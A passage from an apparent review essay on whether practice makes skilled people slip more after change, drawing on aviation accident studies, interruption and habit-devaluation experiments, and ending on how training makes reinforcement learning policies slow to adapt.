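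Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain went further in 2016 and argued that conscious thought contributes to almost all skilled action. Automatic processes control much of the detail, while conscious thought sets strategy and contributes more as the task gets harder. A driver on an icy road doesn't consciously choose each small movement of the wheel, but does consciously decide how fast to take each bend. This would explain why a second task often does little harm to an expert's performance, since under easy conditions the first task leaves enough conscious thought free for the second. It also means that researchers who test experts only on easy tasks are likely to overestimate how automatic expert skill is.

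None of these accounts rules out the slip made by Norman's driver. He is on an easy road that requires little thought, and he is not trying to improve his commuting. In *Oops! I Did it Again* (Mylopoulos, 2021), the philosopher Myrto Mylopoulos attributes such slips to failures of two kinds of attention. Selective attention picks out the object to act on, and when it fails, someone might pour orange juice on their cereal. Sustained attention keeps the intended routine active, and when it lapses, a competing routine can take over, as when someone goes to the sink to wash a dish and washes their hands instead.

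In support, Mylopoulos cites a 1999 study of a tedious task in which people press a key for every digit from one to nine except three. People who report more absent-minded errors in daily life tend to do worse at it. That relationship weakened when the researchers made the task less demanding of sustained attention, even though people still had to avoid pressing the key for threes. This suggests that losing track of the task matters more than failing to suppress the habit. If so, an expert's strong routine does no harm while the expert keeps the present task in mind. However, Mylopoulos does not compare novices with experts, and by her definition someone attempting an action for the first time can't slip.

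Slips differ in this respect from the yips, in which a golfer's wrist jerks during a routine putt. One influential explanation is that anxiety makes golfers attend to movements they would make better without attention. If so, constant monitoring would not prevent every kind of error that skilled people make. The control that Ericsson and Christensen describe would have to apply to what the performer is trying to do, and not to most of the movements.

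### Which results would separate the two sides

When an expert errs after a change, the automaticity account can explain the error by too much practice, and the control account can explain it by the wrong kind of practice or by practice that stopped too soon. To tell the accounts apart, a researcher would have to classify people by their type of practice before testing them. Among doctors with twenty years' experience, the control account predicts that those who still train deliberately will give fewer familiar but wrong diagnoses than those who only see patients. If accumulated repetition entrenches people, the two groups should make these errors about equally often, provided they have seen similar numbers of similar cases.

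The speed of recovery should differ too. Experts who keep control may stumble after a rule change but should adjust within a few attempts once someone tells them about it. If bridge experts took as long to recover under new rules as Shiffrin and Schneider's participants did after the letters changed roles, it would be hard to argue that they had any useful control over their habits.

Giving Grand Masters a distracting task would help show how they resist smothered mate. If they deliberately search for alternatives, counting backwards in sevens should make them miss the shorter mate more often. If years of study have simply made the right pattern easier to recognise, distraction should affect them much less, and their advantage would come more from what they have learned than from control. Woltz and Gardner's pilot study hints that a second task might even help highly practised people. Most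 researchers could not recruit enough Grand Masters for a chess version.

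## 1991 to 2020: accidents and interruptions among practised people

Airline pilots are easier to find than Grand Masters, and they often have to divide their attention between several tasks. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also investigates their accidents in great detail. *The Limits of Expertise* (2007), by Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos, uses these investigations to study the 19 major US airline accidents from 1991 to 2000 in which the NTSB found that crew error was a cause.

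The three researchers go through each accident step by step, considering the mental processes behind the crew's actions. They ask why well-trained pilots would make such errors after thousands of safe flights, and reject the common answer that the pilots lacked skill or care. In their view, competing tasks, ambiguous information and organisational pressure make all experts vulnerable to characteristic errors. They treat skill and error as "opposite sides of the same coin". This resembles Reason's claim about the form of experts' errors, and neither claim establishes whether more practice makes errors more frequent.

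### A normal step left out

In *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory* (2006), Dismukes looked at the 27 major accidents from 1987 to 2001 in which the NTSB found crew error to be a cause. In five of them, a pivotal error was that the crew accidentally skipped a normal step. Two crews did not set the flaps and slats, the movable wing surfaces that provide extra lift at take-off. One left the pitot heat off, one did not set hydraulic pumps to the position needed to lower the landing gear, and one did not arm the spoilers, which help an aircraft stop after landing.

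The two accidents involving flaps happened in 1987 and 1988, outside the decade the book covers. That leaves three of its 19 accidents, or roughly one in six, in which omitted steps played this role. Even among these experts, most accidents did not result from forgetting a routine step.

The pitot heat accident happened at LaGuardia airport in New York on 2 March 1994. While preparing Continental flight 795 for departure in cold, wet weather, the crew did not turn on the heating that keeps ice out of the pitot system, which supplies the airspeed indicators. During the take-off run, the pilots saw that their airspeed readings were wrong and abandoned the take-off at high speed. The aircraft ran off the runway. The missed step seems to have caused no obvious trouble until the aircraft was moving fast, when the crew had little room left to deal with it.

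Dismukes does not identify what diverted that crew, but he explains how a disruption can make pilots miss a familiar step. At many airlines, pilots set the flaps before taxiing, immediately after finishing the checklist that follows engine start. If there is freezing slush on the taxiway, they may have to wait so that it does not spray onto the flaps. Finishing the checklist and being on the ramp normally remind them to set the flaps, but both cues are gone by the time it is safe to do so. They then have to remember the step while doing other work, and may not realise that they are more likely to forget it.

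Psychologists call this kind of remembering prospective memory. People who fail at it can usually say afterwards what they had meant to do, so the failure is a lapse rather than a gap in knowledge. Long practice has taught the pilots to set the flaps at one point in a sequence, so it helps them less when they postpone that step. But a novice who postponed the flaps would also have to remember them later. Experts would be worse off than novices only if confidence in the routine made them less careful about the postponed step, and we cannot compare the two groups from these accidents.

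Dismukes distinguishes such omissions from habit intrusions, which are much closer to Norman's missed turn-off. Suppose a crew has often left an airport by turning left to a heading of 300 degrees, but on one flight the controller assigns 330 degrees. The pilots have to remember the new heading and resist levelling the wings at the old one. Dismukes writes that crews often go back to the habitual heading when they are busy. He doesn't give a rate for this error, although a researcher with recordings of flights and controllers' instructions could presumably calculate one.

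### Safe flights and missing novices

We can't tell from accident files whether experts slip more than novices, because nearly everyone who flies an airliner is an expert. Comparing pilots who have 5,000 hours of experience with those who have 15,000 would be more useful, but only if we knew how many flights each group had made under similar conditions, including those on which nothing went wrong.

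The files also leave out most omissions. The other pilot, a checklist or a warning may catch a missed step before it causes an accident. An omission that leads to an accident has got past all of these, so accident records reflect both how often pilots miss steps and how often the whole system fails to catch them. If experts omit fewer steps but trust each other too much to check, they could have the same accident record as people who omit more and check better.

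Incident reports include errors that ended less badly. Dismukes and his colleagues searched for memory errors in a fifth of the airline reports submitted to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System over a year. They found 75 reports from pilots with enough detail to identify a memory failure clearly. In 74 of these, the pilot had forgotten to do something, and in the other, the pilot had forgotten a piece of information. This is what we would expect of people who know their procedures thoroughly. But the study had no comparison group of student pilots, and its sample contained only memory failures, so we can't use it to compare lapses with mistakes.

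Alexander, who found few slips in reports from the same system, also sorted them by Rasmussen's three levels of control and by the position of the crew member who made the error. Many of the lapses came from inattention, caused by a distraction in the cockpit or by several demands at once. Mistakes often followed misunderstandings between pilots and controllers. These categories are useful for deciding what to fix, but they can't give error rates because skill-based steps that go well aren't reported. Rank is also a poor substitute for experience, because the captain and first officer have different duties and so different opportunities for error.

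Observing ordinary flights could provide a better denominator for error rates. Dismukes's group observed many Boeing 737 flights from a spare cockpit seat. Airlines prescribe almost every action in writing, so an observer can see when a crew departs from the procedure and could also count the steps performed correctly, which would give an error rate per opportunity for experts. To compare experts with beginners, researchers would still need to give both groups the same disruptions in a simulator.

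### Forgetting to resume

Interruptions are common in the cockpit. Before departure, flight attendants, gate agents and mechanics need to speak to the pilots while they work through a long series of steps. Dismukes reports that after an interruption, pilots often continue with the next task instead of returning to the one they left. There may be no clear sign in the cockpit that the earlier task is unfinished, and many other tasks are waiting.

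He and Dodhia studied this problem in people answering blocks of questions similar to those in a US college entrance test. Sometimes a different block suddenly replaced the one they were working on. After the interrupting block, participants were supposed to press a key to return to the first one. If they forgot, the computer moved on to the next block.

| What the researchers added | Interrupted blocks that participants resumed |
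|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% |
| A four-second reminder at the start of the interruption | 65% |
| A four-second blank screen at the start | 65% |
| A message that the interruption had ended | 90% |
| A pause of 8 to 12 seconds before the next block | 88% |

The blank screen helped as much as the written reminder, so participants apparently needed a moment to register that they were leaving something unfinished. The large improvement from the message at the end suggests that most of them still knew what to do but had not thought of it in time.

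These participants had not made thousands of flights, yet without help they failed to return to the interrupted task about half the time. People can forget to resume a task even when they have no strong routine, so an experienced pilot's omission after an interruption does not by itself show that experience makes such errors more likely. To test that, we need to know whether the same people resume tasks less accurately after practice.

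### Keeping one's place

Errors after interruptions are hard to study in everyday tasks because people make too few of them. In one earlier study, participants had to make 50 cups of coffee each to produce enough errors to analyse. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, therefore used an artificial task with an order that people could learn almost immediately.

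The task has seven steps, which follow the order of the letters in the word UNRAVEL. At each step, the participant sees a letter and a digit and makes a choice about one feature. For U, the participant decides whether a character is underlined or italic; for N, whether the letter is near or far from the start of the alphabet; and for R, whether a character is red or yellow. After L, the participant starts again at U. Each step has its own two response keys, so a key press shows which step the participant thought came next, even if the choice is wrong. The screen gives no clue to the correct step, because every display contains the features needed for all seven.

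The researchers tested 300 students and interrupted them after about every six steps. In the first experiment, each interruption required them to type four letters or digits, which took an average of 4.4 seconds. They chose the wrong step 5.8 per cent of the time immediately after an interruption, compared with 1.8 per cent on later steps. In the second experiment, typing two letters took about 2.8 seconds and raised the error rate from 2.0 to 4.3 per cent. By the second step after an interruption, performance had returned to normal.

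Interruptions did not make participants worse at the choices within each step. After an interruption, someone who correctly remembered that R came next was no more likely than usual to confuse red with yellow. A general drop in concentration would probably have made these mistakes more common too, so interruptions seem to have disrupted participants' memory of their place in the sequence. The shorter interruption lasted only about as long as an ordinary step, so the passing of time can't fully explain the effect.

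After the longer interruptions, participants repeated the step they had just completed more often than they skipped the next one. During uninterrupted work, skipping was more common. In a hospital, repeating a step could mean giving a second dose of a drug.

### When practice made resuming worse

Altmann and Hambrick then tested how practice changes this effect. In an experiment published in 2017, 224 people performed a procedural task in two sessions on separate days, while a simple typing task interrupted them at random. According to PsyPost's *Skilled workers more prone to mistakes when interrupted* (2017), people were faster in the second session and more accurate on most measures, but after interruptions they were less accurate than in the first and more often resumed at the wrong step. Altmann and Hambrick's report to the US Navy, *Procedural error and task interruption* (2016), confirms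 that they used UNRAVEL and calls the result counterintuitive.

Neither account gives error rates by session, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. Size matters, because practice also reduced errors elsewhere. Let f be the share of steps that come straight after an interruption. If practice lowers the error rate on other steps by g and raises it after interruptions by h, people make fewer errors overall as long as

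(1 − f)g > fh.

With invented values of half a percentage point for g and two points for h, practice would increase total errors only if interruptions came before more than one step in five. In the 2014 experiments, they came before about one in six. Staff in emergency and critical care may deal with nearly ten interruptions an hour. At that rate, a nurse who performs a step every ten seconds would be interrupted before only about one step in 36, and practice would prevent many more errors than it caused. Practice could still increase harm overall if a repeated dose were much more harmful than the errors practice prevented.

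Altmann and Hambrick explain the result by assuming that someone returning to UNRAVEL recalls the last step performed and uses it to look up the next one. Faster work brings the memories of recent steps closer together in time. After a four-second interruption, a participant who takes three seconds per step completed the last step four seconds ago and the one before it seven seconds ago. If practice cuts each step to two seconds, the earlier step was completed only six seconds ago, and the participant is more likely to confuse the two.

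Altmann applied this to nurses who have to remember whether they have already given a dose. Other things being equal, more experienced nurses should remember less accurately if they work faster. But he added that experts who work both quickly and accurately have probably found ways to keep their place. The participants had only two sessions to develop such methods, so the results may apply more to early practice than to twenty years on a ward.

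Some of the extra speed may also have come from the instructions. In the 2014 experiments, the researchers asked participants who scored above 90 per cent to go faster. If they did the same in 2017, the second session combined practice with pressure to hurry, much as Woltz and Gardner's training did. Having practised participants work at their original pace would be a good test of whether crowded memories cause the errors. If they do, slowing down should remove most of the harm despite the same amount of practice.

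### A lost place is not a captured routine

Choosing the wrong step in UNRAVEL is a slip, since the participant intends to follow the correct order. But the participant is still doing the right task and has only lost their place in it; no other routine has taken over. Norman's driver, in contrast, could know exactly which junction he has reached and still drive home, because the road home is more familiar. Altmann and Hambrick's result therefore supports the claim that practice can increase slips under some conditions, but does not show that it increases capture errors.

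The distinction also affects what might prevent the error. A mark beside the last completed step would help someone who has lost their place, but a sign at the junction reading "home" would not help a driver who has forgotten the fish. Practising the trip to the fish store should help the driver, whereas practising UNRAVEL strengthens memory for the order of the steps, which is little use to someone who can't remember which step they did last.

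In a small pilot study, Altmann, Hambrick and their colleague Kimberly Fenn compared 25 people who had gone without sleep with 27 who had slept. Lack of sleep increased errors in resuming the sequence but did not affect slips in the typing task, which suggests that losing one's place differs from simpler slips. Neither measure involved capture, so the study is only a reason not to treat all slips as one quantity that practice raises or lowers.

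### Practice at the interrupted step

Practice can also reduce errors after an interruption if people practise resuming. Zish, McCurry and Trafton (2020), in *The benefits of practice with interruptions is step-specific*, had students fill in orders on a simulation of the computer systems doctors use to order drugs and tests. After completing a form and emailing the doctor, the student had to click "Close Record" before starting the next order. People easily forget a final step like this because they have already achieved their main goal, just as they may take money from a cash machine and leave the card behind. In a real hospital, leaving a record open can lead staff to enter one patient's drugs under another's name.

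Each interruption covered the form with subtraction problems for 15 seconds. In the first experiment, 57 students made an error at the final step 31 per cent of the time after an interruption but only 1 per cent of the time without one, so they clearly knew what to do. Students were interrupted at that step three, six or nine times, and those interrupted more often made proportionally fewer errors there.

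Students with more interruptions at the final step also had more interruptions elsewhere, so they might have improved at resuming in general. Zish and colleagues tested this by giving another 46 students 18 interruptions each, again with three, six or nine at the final step. The error rate after interruptions was 28 per cent overall, and it still fell with more practice at that step. The researchers concluded that people had learned to connect the form, the subtraction problems and the "Close Record" button, and that general practice with interruptions would probably do little good.

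The second experiment equalised the total practice but also changed how often "Close Record" was the next step after an interruption. It came next half the time for students with nine interruptions at the final step, but only one time in six for those with three. The students may have learned what to expect after a subtraction problem, as well as how to resume at that step. In the first experiment the proportion was always half, so expectation cannot easily explain the improvement there. Together, the two results make a reasonable case for step-specific practice, though neither would be enough alone.

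The same practice that prevents the omission could also produce a capture error. A student who learns to click "Close Record" after subtraction could click it too early when interrupted in the middle of a form. Zish and colleagues analysed errors only at the final step, so they did not test for this.

Altmann and Hambrick's participants also practised resuming, but they got worse. If each session had 40 interruptions, as in the 2014 study, participants would have resumed at each of the seven steps between five and six times per session. That is close to the amount of practice in Zish and colleagues' middle groups, so too little practice at particular steps may not explain the conflicting results. A more likely reason is that an interruption in UNRAVEL could come before any step, so participants couldn't use it to tell which step was next. On the order form, the same interruption repeatedly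 came before the same button, so students could learn to click that button without recalling what they had done last.

Expecting interruptions may also help people to resume. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance in interrupted and uninterrupted multistep task*, Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) gave different groups between 24 and 214 interruptions during a five-step task. The two groups that had interruptions in three quarters of their tasks resumed faster and more accurately than the group with the fewest. They also had more practice at resuming, but practice alone would not explain why the group with the most interruptions was slower than the others when it was not interrupted. Radović and colleagues attribute both effects to a change of strategy, in which people prepare for the interruptions they expect. A skilled person who is rarely interrupted has less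 reason to prepare, and may be working quickly when an interruption comes.

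## 2009 onward: experiments that vary the amount of practice

Chess Grand Masters differ from Candidate Masters in more than hours of practice, and people who stay in a job for twenty years differ from those who leave. If one group slips more, practice is only one possible cause. Researchers can rule out most other causes by randomly assigning people to practise for a short or a long time, since the groups should then be alike in everything else. In these experiments, researchers also know what each person has practised and how many chances to slip each person had, which diaries and accident files seldom show.

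Woltz and Gardner compared different amounts of practice using number puzzles, but most later experiments use simpler tasks. Participants first practise a response to a signal, such as pressing the left key whenever a certain picture appears. The researcher then changes what is correct and counts how often participants still give the old response. The change is either devaluation, where the response no longer earns anything worth having and the person should stop making it, or remapping, where the same signal calls for a different response.

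Researchers developed the devaluation test with rats. A rat moderately trained to press a lever for food presses less after eating its fill of that food, but a rat trained for a long time keeps pressing. If the same is true of people, more practice should make them more likely to continue a response when they no longer want its outcome.

### Three days of pressing for snacks

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, reported that people do behave this way. Thirty-two hungry volunteers pressed buttons in a brain scanner to earn chocolate sweets or corn chips. One abstract picture signalled that sweets were available, and another signalled chips. The volunteers could press as often as they liked, and a reward became available about every ten seconds. Half had two eight-minute sessions on one day, and the other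 half had twelve over three days.

Everyone then ate one of the two foods until it was no longer pleasant, and went back into the scanner for a three-minute test. No food came during the test, so participants could not learn anything new from the results of pressing. The one-day group pressed less for the food they were tired of, while the three-day group kept pressing for both.

The rat experiments predicted this result, but it came from two groups of 16. Memory of the instructions, rather than habit, could also explain it. At the start, participants heard that they could press as much or as little as they liked. The one-day group heard this on the day of the test, while the three-day group had heard it two days earlier and may have remembered it less well.

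### Attempts to repeat the result

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five experiments in which longer training had no reliable effect on how well people adjusted. The last two experiments followed Tricomi and colleagues' procedure closely, but outside a scanner.

| Task | People | Less practice | More practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
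| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press a key to win picture coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Press for snacks (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 presses in a day | about 8,600 presses in three days |
| Press for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 presses in a day | about 11,400 presses in three days |

In the first two experiments, the researchers disconnected the shock electrode from one wrist or removed one earpiece, which made one signal harmless. Participants cut their responses to that signal by an average of 74 and 79 per cent. The noise experiment nearly showed an effect of training, but not in a consistent direction, since the group with 96 trials per signal adjusted about as well as the group with four.

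Small samples probably don't explain these failures. If Tricomi and colleagues had estimated the size of their effect correctly, de Wit and colleagues would have needed only 16 people in total for a good chance of finding it again. In each of the last three experiments, the data were about four times as likely if training had no effect on adjustment as if it had one.

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty then joined a larger test of their own finding. In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*, Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) had four laboratories repeat the snack experiment with 306 people, again comparing one day of training with three. They published their analysis plan in advance. In all five samples, participants pressed less for the food they had eaten, and the amount of training did not significantly change this in any of them.

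The researchers also combined their results with earlier ones from the same task, for a total of 402 people. The average adjustment was slightly smaller after three days than after one (0.41 against 0.54 on a standardised scale), but this difference could easily have arisen by chance. A small effect of training remains possible, but an effect as large as the original looks unlikely.

### Habit, or a wish for more sweets

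Pool and colleagues found a large split among the participants that was not visible in the averages. About a third cut back sharply on the devalued food, while the rest hardly changed. Those who hardly changed made up 68 per cent of the participants trained for one day and 71 per cent of those trained for three. Pool and colleagues suggested that the task might create habits so quickly that most people already had one after a day, so further training could add little.

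Pool and colleagues looked for signs of this among 199 participants who had filled in questionnaires about stress, anxiety and impulsiveness. People low in anxiety and worry did adjust less after longer training, while people high in them adjusted poorly after either amount of training. They had not planned this analysis and called it exploratory.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offered the simpler explanation that many participants still wanted the food. They didn't have to eat their winnings on the spot, so someone full of chocolate could sensibly keep earning it for later. Others might have pressed out of boredom or to do well in the experiment. In any of these cases, the presses would be intentional rather than slips.

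They repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money instead of food. After training, one of the two rewards became a loss. Practising for three days rather than one again made no difference, but this time most students adjusted. Those for whom the devaluation had worked less well were more likely to keep pressing, and some of them had misunderstood the instructions. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the earlier snack-task data, they found the same relationship. They did not find the link with stress.

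This makes instant habits a less convincing explanation for the unresponsive majority, but it doesn't show that the students had no habits. The threat of losing money may have made them more careful, and nothing in the test prevented them from stopping to think. A student who had a strong habit but overrode it every time would perform the same as one without a habit.

### Old responses under a deadline

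Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, found a way to tell these two people apart. They taught 22 participants which of four keys to press for each of four Phoenician letters. Each participant did this twice, with different letters, once practising for 4,000 trials over four days while trying to beat their own best times, and once practising only until they had made five correct responses in a row to each letter. Half did the long condition first.

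The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the four letters and let participants learn the new arrangement without time pressure. Participants needed about 40 trials, whether they had practised the old arrangement for four days or for a few minutes. An ordinary remapping test ends at this point, so it would not have detected a habit.

In the next stage, participants heard four tones, 400 milliseconds apart, and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The letter appeared at a random moment up to 1,200 milliseconds before that tone, which let the researchers control how long each person had to prepare.

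With less than about 300 milliseconds to respond, people were guessing, and each key came up about a quarter of the time. With 300 to 600 milliseconds, those who had practised for four days pressed the old key for the swapped letters much more often than expected from guessing. With more time, these errors fell towards zero and correct responses replaced them. After minimal practice, old responses never rose above the guessing rate.

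Old responses were 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice during the first 300 milliseconds in which accurate responses were possible. In the next 300 milliseconds, the difference was 7 points. General familiarity with the task can't explain this, because half of the participants did the minimal condition after the four-day one and showed no sign of habit with the new letters.

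These errors are close to capture errors, because participants knew the new rule and had just shown they could follow it, but pressed the more practised key. The researchers counted every opportunity for the error, so this is some of the best evidence that practice can raise the error rate per opportunity after a rule changes.

In a second experiment, 14 new participants completed 20,000 trials over 20 days. They took 76 trials to learn the swapped keys, compared with about 40 in the first experiment, and made more old responses while learning, even without time pressure. Under the deadline, old responses were 10 percentage points more common than after four days in the first 300 milliseconds, but practically no more or less common in the next 300.

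This second comparison is weaker because the researchers compared a small new group with the earlier one instead of assigning people at random to four or 20 days. Still, the results suggest diminishing returns, since going from four days of practice to 20 raised the error rate by less than half as much as the first four days had.

### How a habit can exist without showing

Hardwick and colleagues explained the pattern by separating the preparation of a movement from its start. They proposed that seeing the letter makes a person automatically prepare the old response, while a slower process works out the response the new rule requires. When the slower process finishes, its response replaces the old one. The person makes whichever response is ready when they act. In Logan's race between memory and reasoning, whichever finishes first supplies the response, but here the slower process can still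 supply it if the person waits.

Let A(t) be the probability that the old response is ready by time t, and B(t) the probability that the new one is. If the two times are independent, and we ignore guesses and other errors, a person who acts at time t gives the old response with probability

A(t) × [1 − B(t)].

Suppose, using invented figures, that the time needed to prepare each response is normally distributed, with a mean of 400 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 60 for the old response, and a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100 for the new one. Someone who has to act after 400 milliseconds will give the old response 47 per cent of the time. If further practice makes the old response 50 milliseconds faster, that rises to 74 per cent. After 900 milliseconds, the figure is close to zero in both cases, because the new response is almost certainly ready. The extra practice makes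 the old response much more likely when people are hurried, but a test that gives them a second to respond would not detect the change.

This could explain the results after 20 days without assuming that the habit had become harder to override. Hardwick and colleagues took the model they had fitted to the four-day data, changed only the speed of the old response, and predicted the higher peak in errors quite closely. They also found no significant change in how soon participants could produce the correct new response. The extra errors during unhurried learning probably had a similar cause, because people who had spent a month responding fast kept doing so when they no longer needed to.

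Norman's driver doesn't fit this explanation very well, since he has plenty of time before the turn-off to the fish store. He fits better with another part of Hardwick and colleagues' model, which allows for the new response sometimes failing to replace the old one, however long the person waits. If the replacement succeeds with probability ρ, the formula becomes A(t) × [1 − ρB(t)]. With ρ at 0.95, for example, the person would still give the old response 5 per cent of the time after a very long wait.

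The experiment provides some evidence of such lapses. Even with 900 to 1,200 milliseconds to prepare, participants gave the old response more often after four days of practice than after minimal practice. But these errors were rare, and participants were concentrating on the task. The driver's conversation presumably makes him much more likely to lapse, but that is an effect of distraction, and testing it would require a separate experiment that varies both distraction and practice.

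A habit that people override might still slow them down. In 2020, David Luque and colleagues proposed measuring the extra time people take to switch away from a trained response, which they expected to be more sensitive than counting errors. This is reasonable, because a driver who hesitates at the junction and then turns correctly has made no error, but the habit of driving home may have caused the hesitation. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later study gave the same people both this test and the deadline test and found no correlation between the two measures. At least one of them must therefore reflect something besides the strength of a single underlying habit.

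Speed also matters in tasks with longer movements. In *Oops! I can't believe I did that!!*, Clark (2010) taught people a routine series of hand movements and then altered some of the cues. Older adults made fewer slips than younger ones, apparently because they worked more slowly. This agrees with Reason's observation that young people slip more often, and it suggests that people with decades of practice can compensate by taking a little longer.

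### Why the experiments disagree

The simplest explanation for the differing results would be that de Wit and Pool used too little training. De Wit and colleagues raised this possibility, citing a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. At first sight the amount of practice counts against it, because the Amsterdam participants made about 11,400 presses and Hardwick's participants needed only 4,000 trials.

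In the snack task, each picture stayed on the screen for 20 to 40 seconds while the person pressed repeatedly, so a single trial included many presses. Tricomi and colleagues' participants saw food pictures only 144 times over three days, or 72 times for each food, while Hardwick's participants responded to each letter about 1,000 times. If a habit depends on how often a signal and a response occur together, counting presses may greatly overestimate how much practice the snack experiments provided.

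Participants may also have had too much time for old responses to show. De Wit and colleagues displayed each picture for one second in the coin task. The Amsterdam group took an extra test in which each picture appeared for 800 milliseconds, and they pressed for the unwanted snack on fewer than three of 27 occasions, on average. By Hardwick's measurements, however, most old responses appear when people have less than 600 milliseconds to prepare, which is less time than either test allowed.

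Rafei and colleagues tested this directly. They trained two groups on the same task for six days, with 1,440 trials in all, and then gave both groups between 200 and 1,400 milliseconds to prepare. For 28 people, they swapped the correct response to two of the four pictures. When these people had only 200 to 500 milliseconds to prepare, they responded correctly to 89 per cent of the unchanged pictures but only 64 per cent of the changed ones. With more time, they gave the old responses much less often, as in Hardwick's experiment.

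The other 29 people learned that one reward had lost its value and that they should not respond to the pictures that led to it. They held back about 83 per cent of the time even with the least time to prepare, and extra time made no clear difference. Some of this success probably came from responding slowly, since they also failed to respond to about a fifth of the pictures that still earned a reward. After allowing for this, Rafei and colleagues found that people acted slightly more habitually when hurried, but the effect was far smaller than in the group that had to switch responses.

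A deadline alone is therefore not enough to expose old responses, because it also matters whether the person must make a different response or none. Someone who must act on the tone will use whatever response is ready, but someone who may stay still can wait. Norman's driver has to act, because the car is moving and he must take one road or the other.

Forgetting is another problem with devaluation tests. Before the test, Rafei and colleagues asked participants which reward each picture led to. Accuracy had dropped from 93 per cent on the first day to 79 per cent, and participants who remembered less tended to be worse at holding back. Someone who presses because they have forgotten which reward the picture leads to is making a mistake rather than a slip. Longer training could increase or reduce such forgetting, so the total number of presses for a worthless reward is a poor measure of slips.

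Practice may still have no general effect on how people cope with change, and positive results may depend on details of the task. Experiments by Schmidt and colleagues (2020) give this some support. They trained people on associations with certain words for a long time and introduced other words only shortly before changing the associations for both. In the first experiment, people quickly learned new associations for the recent words but not for the overtrained ones. In the second and third, they learned new associations for both, but the old associations continued to affect them.

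With time to prepare, people in these experiments who had practised for three or four days generally adjusted as well as those who had hardly practised, so more practice does not seem to make people slip more whenever circumstances change. But Hardwick's results, along with Woltz and Gardner's, suggest that practice has some drawback. After four days, Hardwick's participants had an old response ready, and they made it when they had to choose between actions before the correct one was available. Other laboratories have also found that old responses appear mainly when people have little time to prepare. The additional effect of 20 days of practice was found in only 14 people, and the experiment would be worth repeating with random assignment.

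### Days in the laboratory and years at work

Whether laboratory practice is small compared with everyday practice depends on the everyday task. A typist at 60 words a minute makes about 300 keystrokes a minute, and so would match the 20,000 keystrokes of Hardwick's 20 days in little more than an hour. But a commuter who drives home 200 times a year would need 25 years to make the journey 5,000 times, which is how often Hardwick's second group responded to each letter.

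The commuter's practice also differs in that he spreads it over years, in changing weather and traffic, and thinks about other things while he drives. He also has to leave his usual route now and then, which gives him some practice at exceptions, whereas Hardwick's participants never met one until the test. The laboratory results are therefore probably a better guide to someone whose procedure has just changed after years of uniform work than to someone who has always dealt with variations.

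Some evidence suggests that years of practice can have effects that a few days do not. Rafei and colleagues describe an experiment by Du and Haith in which people had to withhold responses under time pressure. Extensive practice made withholding harder only for associations people had learned long before the experiment, such as A with 1 and B with 2. Nobody assigned these people to learn the alphabet for different lengths of time, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from practice. It does suggest that failures to find an effect with newly trained responses may not apply to very old ones.

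A single key press is also simpler than most professional routines. In *Inducing Slips of Action*, Clark (2007) had 30 students perform a sequence of hand movements, and they slipped most often when a changed cue required a different movement from the one they expected. Students who slipped more in the task also reported more lapses of attention in daily life. Slips in the laboratory therefore seem to have something in common with ordinary absent-mindedness, though the correlation could reflect differences in attention more than in habit.

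To settle the question for professionals, researchers would need to assign people to months or years of the same routine, change one step, and then test them with and without time to think. Few people would agree to take part, and employers would probably not let a researcher decide who gets the experience. Researchers can at least choose how much training simulated agents get.

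## 2018 to 2026: whether longer training commits reinforcement learning agents to routines

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Researchers can save copies of the policy after 10,000 and 100,000 steps, then test both in the same altered task. They also have a complete record of what the agent has practised. A simulated agent can take millions of steps in an hour, far more practice than Hardwick's volunteers got in 20 days.

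"More training" can still mean different things. The algorithm may update the network more often using the same experience. The agent may repeat one successful path more often. It may also train in new mazes or on new instructions, which gives it practice at exceptions. And many agents take fewer random actions as training continues, so they see less of what lies off their usual path. In an ordinary training run, updates and repetitions increase while exploration declines. If the agent then fails in an altered task, we can't tell from the length of its training which of these changes was responsible.

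### Why a near-certain policy changes slowly

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B. Let θ be the network's score for A minus its score for B. A formula called the softmax turns this into the probability of choosing A, which with two actions is p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). If A earns r_A on average and B earns r_B, the expected reward is p × r_A + (1 − p) × r_B. Its slope with respect to θ is

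p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B).

Many algorithms change θ in proportion to this slope. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but 0.0099 when p is 0.99. If B suddenly becomes the better action, an agent that chooses A 99 per cent of the time will therefore begin to shift towards B about 25 times more slowly than one that chooses A and B equally often. It tries B only once in a hundred choices, so it rarely receives B's higher reward.

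Adding up these small changes gives the total training needed to bring p back down to 0.5:

2 ln(p/(1 − p)) + p/(1 − p) − (1 − p)/p.

| Probability of A when rewards change | Training needed to bring it down to 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 13 |
| 99% | 108 |
| 99.9% | 1,013 |

The units depend on the learning rate and the difference in reward, so only the ratios matter. If the reward difference is the same size before and after the change, the agent needs exactly as much training to unlearn A as it needed to learn it. Training from 99 to 99.9 per cent improves performance by less than one percentage point, which would be hard to notice in the training score, but it makes unlearning take more than nine times as long.

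The calculation applies only to an agent that keeps learning after the change and has to discover the better action by trial. A policy that no longer learns will not correct itself. Some algorithms reward the agent slightly for remaining uncertain, which keeps p away from 1. If a teacher instead shows the agent B, the usual training rule changes θ in proportion to p, so an agent that was 99 per cent committed to A starts to correct itself almost as fast as possible.

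### Overtraining a simulated lever-presser

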